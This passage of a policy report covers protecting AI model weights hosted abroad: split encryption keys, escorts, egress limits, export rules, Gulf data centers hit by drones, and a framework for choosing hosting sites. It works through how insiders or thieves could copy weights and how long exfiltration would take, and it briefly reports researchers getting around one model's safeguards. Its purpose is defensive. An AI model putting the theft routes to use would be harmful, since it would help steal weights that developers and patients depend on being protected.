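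| 3 ministry data staff | Clean records and submit training jobs | No downloads of weights; differential privacy; safety tests before release |
| 2 outside evaluators | Question a separate copy for four weeks | Invented patients, part of the test set each, accounts that expire on the last day |
| 2 custodians at the developer and 2 at the ministry | Approve key release and recovery from backups | One person from each side must agree |

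The developer holds the key to the base weights, and the ministry holds the key to the add-on. This keeps the developer from taking away weights that contain traces of patients' files, and ministry staff from decrypting the base model on their own. The fine-tuned model needs both keys to start, so either side can stop it by withholding its key. If the ministry does so, the clinics can fall back on the base model, but if the developer does, they have no model.

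Suppose someone uses an administrator's account at two on a Sunday morning to request new software on a serving machine. The request needs the developer's approval, so the developer's duty engineer phones the administrator, who knows nothing about it. The engineer cancels the account and calls the ministry's official on duty. If a server then restarts without explanation, either the engineer or the official can order a disconnection. The developer withholds the key until two escorts have inspected the server, and the clinics work from paper in the meantime.

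The plan depends most on the escorts. With an escort's help, a dishonest technician could fit an interposer during a booked visit, and the logs would show routine maintenance. Using two escorts with different employers makes this harder to arrange. The developer can also choose them at short notice, so that a technician doesn't know in advance whom to bribe.

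## What do export rules and government programs require?

As of early December 2026, no general US export rule specifies how developers must protect model weights they store abroad, so the contract would determine whether the health ministry's site has escorts, an egress limit and split keys. The US government wrote a rule on protecting weights in January 2025, with conditions much like the protections described above, but never enforced them. Its newer rules mostly control who can use AI chips.

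### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs most US export controls. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a category of controlled goods for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The category covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, including models trained abroad on chips made with US technology. Exporting these weights required a license, which the bureau would refuse by default unless the destination was one of 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom.

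The rule did not cover published weights. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. If open models stay less than a year behind, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, the rule would have stopped covering each closed model about a year after its release. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet.

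A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners could store weights in most other countries without a license if it met security conditions there. The ministry's developer could therefore have used an American cloud company's local region. Sending the weights to the ministry's own data center would have required a license that the bureau would probably have refused.

The bureau chose the 18 partners partly for their measures against diversion, in which controlled technology reaches people who aren't allowed to have it. It set security conditions for each facility and did not grade the partners' cyber defenses. Facility conditions fit the evidence from past breaches better than a national score would.

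| Condition for storing weights abroad | What it would have meant at the ministry's site |
|---|---|
| Dedicated devices that no other organization uses | No sharing of servers with other agencies |
| A cap on each interface's output, set by what its legitimate work needs | An egress limit like the 300 megabytes a day suggested above |
| A narrow, reviewed interface wherever the weights could leak within six months | Not triggered at 300 megabytes a day |
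| US federal security controls for high-impact cloud systems (FedRAMP High), with a yearly outside audit | An approved assessor would have to inspect the site |
| No windows around the servers, and either constant patrols or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response | Guards on site or very close by |
| Vetting of everyone with unescorted access, and an insider threat program | Escorts for most local technicians |
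| Procedures to prevent seizure of the chips | Little protection against the host government's own police |

To steal the 3.6-terabyte model in Brown and colleagues' estimates in six months, a thief would have to send out about 20 gigabytes a day, or 2 gigabytes after tenfold compression. The conditions don't mention compression, but the ministry's limit is low enough to pass the six-month test either way. A service with 100 million users would fail the test, so it would need the narrow interface.

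These conditions are closest to RAND's SL3, the level that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. They don't require confidential computing, which RAND recommends for SL4 and above. A site could have met every condition and still been vulnerable to a leading state's hackers.

The rule also used access to chips as a reward for good security. Data center owners that accepted the conditions could apply to become "validated end users" and import large numbers of advanced chips without a separate license for each order. A company from the United States or one of the 18 partners could get a single approval covering sites in most of the world. It could put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside this group of countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies from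 elsewhere needed a separate approval for each country and an arrangement between their government and the US government, and they had to stay under a cap that rose over time.

According to Morrison Foerster's law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments protested the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The announcement came before the January 15, 2026 deadline for meeting the storage conditions, so no company ever had to meet them. The rule formally remained in effect until November 19, 2026, when a new rule removed most of it, including ECCN 4E091.

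### Security duties that remain

A few US rules still mention security, but they apply to chips. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires the exporter to certify that the buyer "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures" (Federal Register, 2026). A program for validated data centers, begun in October 2024, was meant to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export License Exception Expanded*). It is unclear how much of that program survives the November 2026 rule, so an operator that wants to rely on it should ask an export lawyer. The government can also attach conditions to a single license or agreement. It has treated some countries separately, as when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased exports to the United Arab Emirates in July.

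The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to protect weights. Those that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act doesn't define "adequate" as specifically as an output cap would. A developer that sells in Europe should probably assume that the duty also covers a copy in the ministry's building, since a theft there would expose the same model. But European regulators would have trouble inspecting that building.

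President Trump's Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program to promote exports of American AI. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular countries, and the government can help with financing and diplomacy. Each package must include measures to secure its models and systems, and each proposal must explain who will build, own and operate the data centers. The order sets no minimum standard for the security measures, so a package with little more than a firewall could satisfy it. A ministry that buys a package still has to ask who holds the encryption keys and who vets the technicians.

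### The November 2026 rule on chips

The United States has required licenses since November 2023 for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips end up. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that the government reaffirmed this in May 2026. However, a Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else owned. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, and that the House voted 369 to 22 that month for a bill that would let the bureau control remote access.

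The new rule avoids this problem by controlling the chips instead of the service. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles), or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centers count together, and the rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

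Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. The stated reason is the risk of diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule as a whole is meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

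The November rule addresses diversion but not weak cyber defenses, and a data center can have either problem without the other. A well-secured data center in Singapore could rent thousands of chips to a Chinese company while keeping all the weights it hosts safe. A neglected government data center that serves only local clinics could leave its weights open to any competent thief.

The list of five countries is therefore not a guide to which places have poor security. It includes Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, which the ITU puts in its top tier for cybersecurity, though that ranking may be weak evidence. It omits Costa Rica, where hackers shut down the health service in 2022. The risks of chip diversion and model theft can overlap, because a manager who takes bribes to hide the real user of some chips might also take one to copy a model.

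The exclusion for American companies also follows from the concern about diversion. A US cloud company can bring chips to its own site in Jakarta without this license, even if its security is worse than that of an Indonesian operator that needs one. The exclusion may improve weight security by accident if it leads ministries to choose foreign-run cloud regions that are separate from government networks. It could also lead them to pick an operator for its nationality and check little else.

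The rule may change, since the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. Because the bureau didn't write this one, it is harder to predict how its licensing staff will apply the details.

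### The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, so the public description comes mostly from Anthropic.

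The order was broader than the Diffusion Rule, which had not restricted access to models over the internet and had exempted foreign employees of American companies from its weight controls.

The concern was misuse, and nobody suggested that anyone had stolen weights. Anthropic said the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

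The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had reviewed the national security concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a license to export either model or give foreigners in the United States access to it (quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic planned to bring back Fable 5 gradually, while it said the government had cleared Mythos 5 for American organizations.

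If the ministry had been using Fable 5 over the internet, its clinics would have lost the model overnight. Running the model inside the country would probably not have helped, because the developer holds the key to the base weights and would have had to withhold it. Some governments see this as a reason to want a model that no foreign government can switch off. At the very least, the ministry's plan for outages should also cover a foreign government ordering the developer to cut off access.

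### Chinese controls and data-residency laws

China may soon control where its companies' models run. On October 16, 2026, it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

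Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft controls copies of models abroad but not remote use or published models. The US has now dropped that approach for weights, so a ministry that wants to host a closed Chinese model may face more paperwork over the weights than one that chooses an American model. Neither government restricts models that anyone can already download.

Data-residency laws, by contrast, require data to stay in the country. Indonesia's Government Regulation 71 of 2019, for example, requires public bodies to keep and process their data at home unless the technology isn't available there. An Indonesian health ministry would therefore need local servers, but the November 2026 rule requires a US license for advanced chips in those servers unless an American company is the user. The easiest way to comply with both rules would be to use an American cloud company's data centers in Indonesia.

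Data residency laws specify where patient files must be kept but cover model protection in much less detail. They can increase the risk to weights because they rule out remote access to a model hosted abroad. A government could reduce this conflict between data residency and weight security by allowing summaries or anonymized records to leave the country.

### Who would check that a site complies?

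Security conditions do little unless someone checks compliance. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American compliance systems from industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such systems work less well when they lack a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, or real penalties. They also outlined three systems for AI developers and a fourth option based on self-regulation. The ratings in the table are their judgments.

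| Approach | How it checks security | Penalty for failing | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards in law for all high-risk developers | Government inspections, audits and break-in tests; protection for whistleblowers | Graduated penalties, up to suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to the US government | Outside assessors and regular scans | Loss of the authorization | Medium | Medium |
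| Certification by an industry body | Outside audits and a public register | Loss of the certificate, with publicity | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal checks | None | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues designed their security requirements for American developers, and they work differently when the weights are in another country. If a ministry abroad hosts a model, a US law could bind the model's developer, but American inspectors couldn't enter the ministry's building without the host government's consent. Authorization for US government use would probably cover only the systems that US agencies use, not the ministry's copy. An industry certificate could apply to a site anywhere, but companies that write their own standard may make it easy to meet.

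The Diffusion Rule combined parts of these approaches and might suit foreign sites better. A private assessor would have inspected each validated data center every year, and an operator that failed could have lost its access to chips. The operator would have had to let the assessor in to keep its approval, and the US could have stopped shipments without going to a foreign court. But only assessors that had already certified a cloud provider at FedRAMP High could do the inspections, so there might not have been enough of them for sites around the world. Changes at a site could also have gone undetected until the next yearly audit.

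### Should security conditions be binding?

The main argument for binding conditions is that neither the company paying for security nor the host government would suffer all the harm from a theft, so both have reason to spend too little. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that skips the escorts and audits can offer the ministry a lower price. Mitch and colleagues point out that the authorities behind the seven American systems set them up because they thought the market alone would not produce adequate safeguards. A common standard would also help ministries that don't know what security to ask for.

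Opponents raise serious concerns. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could slow innovation, shut out small companies and weaken American competitiveness. *AI Export Controls*, from the US policy institute American Action Forum, makes a similar argument about proposed laws on remote access to chips and exports of AI systems. Some customers would turn to suppliers in other countries, which may require less security. The requirements also would not prevent distillation, even if everyone complied perfectly.

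Written conditions also go out of date. The bureau admitted that training compute was only a proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures. Requirements for guards and passwords may become just as outdated now that AI has made break-ins so much easier. A company that met an old standard might also feel entitled to do nothing more.

The Diffusion Rule's history suggests another objection, that governments can change their requirements in less time than it takes to build a data center. An operator that started work on the rule's storage conditions in January 2025 would have learned four months later that it didn't need to meet them.

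The case for a narrow rule on storing weights looks stronger than the case for the whole Diffusion Rule. The caps on computing power and the unequal treatment of countries burdened many companies and governments that would never hold frontier weights. The storage conditions would have affected only the few companies that do. Dedicated servers and output caps are also fairly cheap at a small site, and Anthropic already limits its outgoing traffic though no law requires it. The yearly audits and the full set of federal controls would cost much more, and a small operator might reasonably need several years to meet them.

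The ministry and the developer could copy the dedicated-server requirement, the output cap and the six-month test into their contract without waiting for a new rule. The test would use the model's compressed size.

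## What has the data center build-out in the Gulf shown about choosing a site?

The build-out in the Gulf has shown that a country can have highly rated cyber defenses and still be a risky place to host a model. ITU puts both the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia in its top tier for cybersecurity, and both can afford good engineers. The hazards there come more from who controls the operator, which other governments the host country deals with, and war than from weak cyber defenses.

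The Gulf is the largest test so far of hosting American AI abroad. It has produced little evidence about weight theft, because the biggest site was still under construction in late November 2026, but Iranian drone strikes on three American data centers in March provided a lot of evidence about availability.

### The 2025 agreements

When President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, his administration laid out a framework for sending hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. Trump and the UAE's president also unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal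 to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

In return for chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers built by Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, describes these terms.

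The chips arrived slowly. Middle East Eye describes a plan to send 400,000 chips to projects run by American firms in the UAE and 100,000 to G42, the Emirati company that leads the campus. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department waited until November 2025 to authorize 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the sales. Humain received at least some of its chips that December, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them.

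### Who runs the Abu Dhabi campus

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and OpenAI are partners in the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, judges in its profile *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them.

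For a developer, this arrangement is closer to using a government's own data center than to renting space in a private one. A private operator might resist an improper request from a security agency, or at least warn the developer. G42 is less likely to do either, because the same man oversees both the company and the security agencies. The UAE may have no wish to steal weights, and its hope of hosting American models for decades gives it good reason not to. But the developer has to rely on that incentive, because the operator offers little independent protection.

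The first 200 megawatts should open in 2026. Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction on November 23, and projected that two buildings would start running in December with the computing power of about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It based that projection on a satellite image from November 2025, before the war, so the date is quite uncertain. It expects the full gigawatt around January 2028.

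### Which chips and models the UAE may have

A July 2026 US rule sorts recipients in the UAE by who they are. The table summarizes the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Defense Ministry | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
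| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Yes | Lapses on April 6, 2027, unless the US government acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No end date |
| Other companies | No | May apply; the Commerce Department has 30 days to decide |

If the health ministry were Emirati, it could now import chips for its own data center without a US license. Running its own data center is the arrangement in which a break-in at another agency is most likely to reach the weights. The rule sets no security requirements for an approved recipient's data centers or the models in them. It helps slightly with physical security by letting the listed American companies import equipment such as thermal cameras without a license.

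G42 and Core42 can avoid a new application if they become American companies by the April deadline. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will do so, with mostly American investors. This would give the US government greater oversight of the company, according to Just Security, but it would not change who could enter a data center in Abu Dhabi.

No general US export rule limits which closed models a company may store in the UAE. In May 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that a second phase of the company's partnership with G42 could involve exporting model weights (Free Malaysia Today, *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, 2024). By November 2025, Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others (Microsoft, 2025). This suggests that the chips run the models themselves, in which case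 closed weights were already in the country. Microsoft did not name the models or explain how it protects them.

### The Microsoft and G42 safeguards

The best-known security terms in the Gulf come from the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft and G42 signed when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between two private companies, though they consulted the US and UAE governments closely while writing it. Microsoft says both companies must meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and data protection. They must also check who their customers are, which helps prevent a Chinese company from renting chips under another name.

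G42 made other changes to reassure Washington. It promised to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). But Axios cites a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoun took over those stakes, so G42's owner may have kept an interest in them. ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* reports that Smith has since praised G42's "enormous progress" on the systems it needs to comply with US law.

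Independent confirmation of this progress is harder to find. Microsoft has a seat on G42's board and can probably see a good deal, but it also owns part of G42 and plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE by the end of 2029. Microsoft describes a compliance system based on "industry best practices and auditing standards" without naming an outside auditor. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have required a yearly outside audit.

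The US government can check some things, since the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an export control officer in the UAE and Microsoft's earlier chip licenses came with security conditions. If Microsoft failed to meet those conditions, the bureau could refuse the next shipment. Since July, neither Microsoft nor G42 has needed a license for most shipments, so the bureau has lost much of that leverage, at least until G42's approval comes up in April.

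A developer whose model runs on these machines shouldn't assume that the agreement protects it, and needs its own contractual right to inspect and test the site.

### The case against putting weights in the Gulf

Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer, an AI policy publication, in late 2024 that it would be "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights" at data centers abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, agreed, saying that US intelligence agencies can do less in another country to investigate or prevent a theft. Both were talking mainly about models trained abroad, but their argument applies at least as well to sites that only serve models, since such sites need usable weights and often have less control over their hardware.

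Just Security extends this argument to the July rule, contending that weights may now be harder to protect because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf than it had when chips needed licenses.

The critics also worry about China. Axios noted in 2024 that the UAE and China remained close economic partners and kept military ties. Pilz warned that Gulf companies could rent computing power to Chinese customers or train models for them. A promise to cut AI ties with China addresses some of these concerns, but it doesn't remove Chinese suppliers from the phone network or Chinese businesses from nearby buildings.

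Just Security pointed out that the July rule had removed limits on remote access by Chinese companies, because those limits were conditions of the old licenses. The November rule on remote access has probably narrowed that gap by requiring a license when a data center will supply Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. The July rule also left restrictions based on the chips' final use in place. Stargate UAE would pass the November threshold by renting Chinese companies 0.3% of the computing power projected for its first two buildings, but enforcing the rule would still require someone to find out who the customers were.

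These arguments are good reasons to expect higher risk, but neither article documents a theft of weights from a Gulf site. The argument about investigations seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's intentions. If weights were stolen in Abu Dhabi, American investigators would need the cooperation of a government whose national security adviser controls the operator.

### The case for building there

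Supporters of building in the Gulf point first to electricity. An Institute for Progress report, as described by Transformer, projected that AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while total American generation would grow by only about 30. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, said the Gulf states have plenty of resources, lighter permitting and a record of building power plants fast.

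They also have money. The US government values Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. OpenAI signed more agreements in Abu Dhabi in the fall of 2026, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A developer that depends on investment from a country may find it awkward to refuse that country a copy of its best model.

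The UAE had only a small advantage in speed before the war. In an economic model cited by Just Security, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months there, compared with 24 in the United States. The war has probably erased that lead. If it causes a six-month delay, raises construction costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10%, and adds war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending per year, as Just Security assumes, a data center in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States.

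The diplomatic argument is that Gulf governments will buy AI from someone, and if the US refuses to sell, they may turn to China, leaving the US no say in how they use it. Fist thought offering chips with conditions could become the basis for a wider system of AI governance. The US government justified its July rule partly on diplomatic grounds, citing the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its work on export controls. Just Security objects that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return, which leaves little of the conditional bargain Fist had in mind.

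The diplomatic and economic arguments are stronger for building data centers in the Gulf than for putting the most valuable model weights in them. Abundant electricity is useful for any model, and a partner can use American technology without hosting a developer's strongest system. Critics mostly object to hosting those few systems there, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

### The strikes of March 2026

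Early on March 2, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, reported errors at one of its Bahrain facilities. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status messages, shows that for most of that day AWS described a "localized power issue" that would take at least a day to fix. Shortly after midnight (UTC), AWS disclosed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had damaged one in Bahrain by exploding or crashing nearby. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

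The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the incident was the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center.

| Date in 2026 | State of the AWS sites |
|---|---|
| March 3 | Two of three zones in the UAE badly impaired; one facility in Bahrain damaged |
| Later in March | Drone activity disrupts Bahrain again |
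| April 30 | Amazon expects recovery to take several months |
| July | Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain data centers after a ceasefire collapses |
| September 15 | AWS gives up on restoring Bahrain and one UAE zone |

Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* gives the April estimate, and Just Security reports the July strike. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that by September AWS had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that Bahrain customers had not already moved. AWS was still working on the two other UAE sites, although one had been running normally on March 3. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach.

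Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that back each other up. This works well against a fire or a power cut. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that it failed in the Gulf because the attacks damaged several sites at once. A second site in the same country may therefore be no help in a war, even though it would have helped against ransomware in Indonesia.

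AWS urged customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia, subject to their data residency requirements. A ministry required by law to keep patient files in the country couldn't legally have followed that advice, and anything stored only in Bahrain is now gone. The law could allow an encrypted backup abroad, with a key that only the ministry holds.

A foreign cloud company's local region is usually safer from government breaches because it shares little with the state. In the Gulf, however, foreign ownership made the sites targets. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. A locally owned data center might have been less attractive to Iran, but Iran also threatened the campus of G42, which partners with American companies.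 In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the campus, Stargate UAE, and claimed to show its location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been targeted by Iran.

### How the war changed the plans

The projects are going ahead. Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued after its builders took steps to protect workers at the height of the war. Humain is still planning more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion. AWS told customers it is working to replace its damaged infrastructure.

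But the design of the Abu Dhabi project will probably change. According to The Straits Times, four people familiar with the plans expect a network of data centers around the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. Officials are also considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details. Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a final decision.

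Spreading data centers across several sites makes it harder to destroy them all, but it could make theft easier if each site holds a copy of the same weights. A developer could avoid most of this added risk by keeping its strongest model at one or two sites. Underground halls are a better compromise, since a site with a few guarded tunnels is hard to bomb and hard to enter unnoticed.

### How a strike could expose weights

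AWS's messages and the news reports about the strikes describe damage, outages and lost data, but not data theft. Any account of how an attack like this could endanger confidentiality is therefore an inference.

The sudden loss of power would at least help protect the weights, because weights in a chip's memory disappear when the machine shuts down. A site that gets its decryption keys from abroad would therefore lose its service without exposing the weights. Unencrypted logs, backups and fine-tuned weights would be less safe.

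The danger grows once people enter the damaged building. Firefighters, soldiers, engineers and insurers may all need access, and nobody will make a fire crew wait for two escorts. AWS mentioned coordinating its repairs with local authorities. If a wall is open and the cameras are off, a thief could take drives or fit an interposer to an unpowered server, and people might mistake signs of tampering for other damage.

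During repairs after a strike, the developer would find it harder to follow its rule of withholding the key after an unexplained restart, because every machine restarts at once and the strike is an obvious explanation. The inspectors who should check the machines may have left the country, and clinics treating the wounded would press for the model to come back. A tired engineer might well approve all the machines together.

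Emergency relocation also carries risks. The 3.6-gigabyte add-on fine-tuned on patient files would take 12 days to transfer out under the 300-megabyte daily limit, even if the clinics sent nothing else. Staff would be tempted to lift the limit, which would let an intruder already in the network send out the base model as well. The new site might also be less secure, because the developer would be competing for chips with every other displaced customer and would have little choice.

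Most of this is avoidable if the developer and the ministry prepare in peacetime. The developer has other copies of the base weights, so its staff should erase the copy at the site instead of evacuating it, and leave the egress limit in place. If an encrypted copy of the add-on is already somewhere safe, nothing has to leave the site during the crisis. The contract should name the replacement site and require someone the developer trusts to inspect every surviving server before it receives a key. It should also require a count of the drives, including those in the rubble.

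## Which models should be hosted where?

Developers can reasonably host a closed model in a country with weak cyber defenses if its theft would do little damage or if the site itself is well protected. They should keep the few models with dangerous abilities out of these countries until openly released models can match them. Most decisions fall between these extremes, and a developer and a ministry can work through them in four steps.

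### The four steps

The developer begins by assessing the harm that would follow if someone stole the weights, including sales lost to imitators, attacks a thief could carry out with the model, and injury to people whose records were used in fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that a rigorous risk assessment should determine how openly a developer releases a model. The same assessment would help the developer decide where to host a model, since a theft amounts to an unplanned release to at least one party.

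Next, the developer and the ministry rate the site on evidence from the building itself, such as audit findings, break-in tests, links to government networks and the egress limit. A national maturity score is a poor guide to any of these. The rating should be a range, because even ten clean tests leave a lot of doubt. The developer should use the pessimistic end when a theft could be disastrous.

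They then list the alternatives, because a ministry that compares a local model only with having no model will nearly always want the local one, even if remote access would meet most of its needs.

The last step is the comparison. Local hosting makes sense if

added benefit > added chance of theft × loss

The benefit is the yearly gain over the best alternative, minus running costs and the cost of outages. The developer's other sites keep their copies whatever the ministry decides, so the new site's entire yearly chance of theft is added risk.

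Neither side should do this calculation alone, because both have reason to put the loss too low.

### How open models shrink the loss

A stolen model is worth much less once anyone can download an equally good one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

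Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This possibility matters less for a foreign serving site, which would normally hold only models that customers can already use.

Other estimates, which vary with the model and the skill, come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

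| Estimate | Ability and open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General; Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General; average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General; GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General; DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber; GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber; GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
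| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber; GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Three months is a fair current estimate for general ability, and six or seven months for hacking. The difference matters more than it seems to. Suppose a model is in service for a year and a theft is equally likely on any day. A thief who strikes on the first day gets the whole lead over open models, and one who strikes after they have caught up gets none of it. On average,

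months of lead stolen = (delay in months)² ÷ 24

The average thief gains about 11 days with a three-month delay and about two months with a seven-month delay, more than five times as much. This assumes that harm grows steadily with the time the thief is ahead.

The developer can also base an egress limit on this delay, since the limit only has to make copying the model take longer than open models need to catch up. If the site's spare capacity is below 4 gigabytes a day, sending out the 360-gigabyte compressed model from the earlier examples takes at least three months. For a seven-month delay, spare capacity would have to be about 1.7 gigabytes a day. The ministry's limit leaves only 150 megabytes a day to spare, so a thief at that site would have to get into the hall and copy the model onto a drive.

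### Why dangerous abilities may be different

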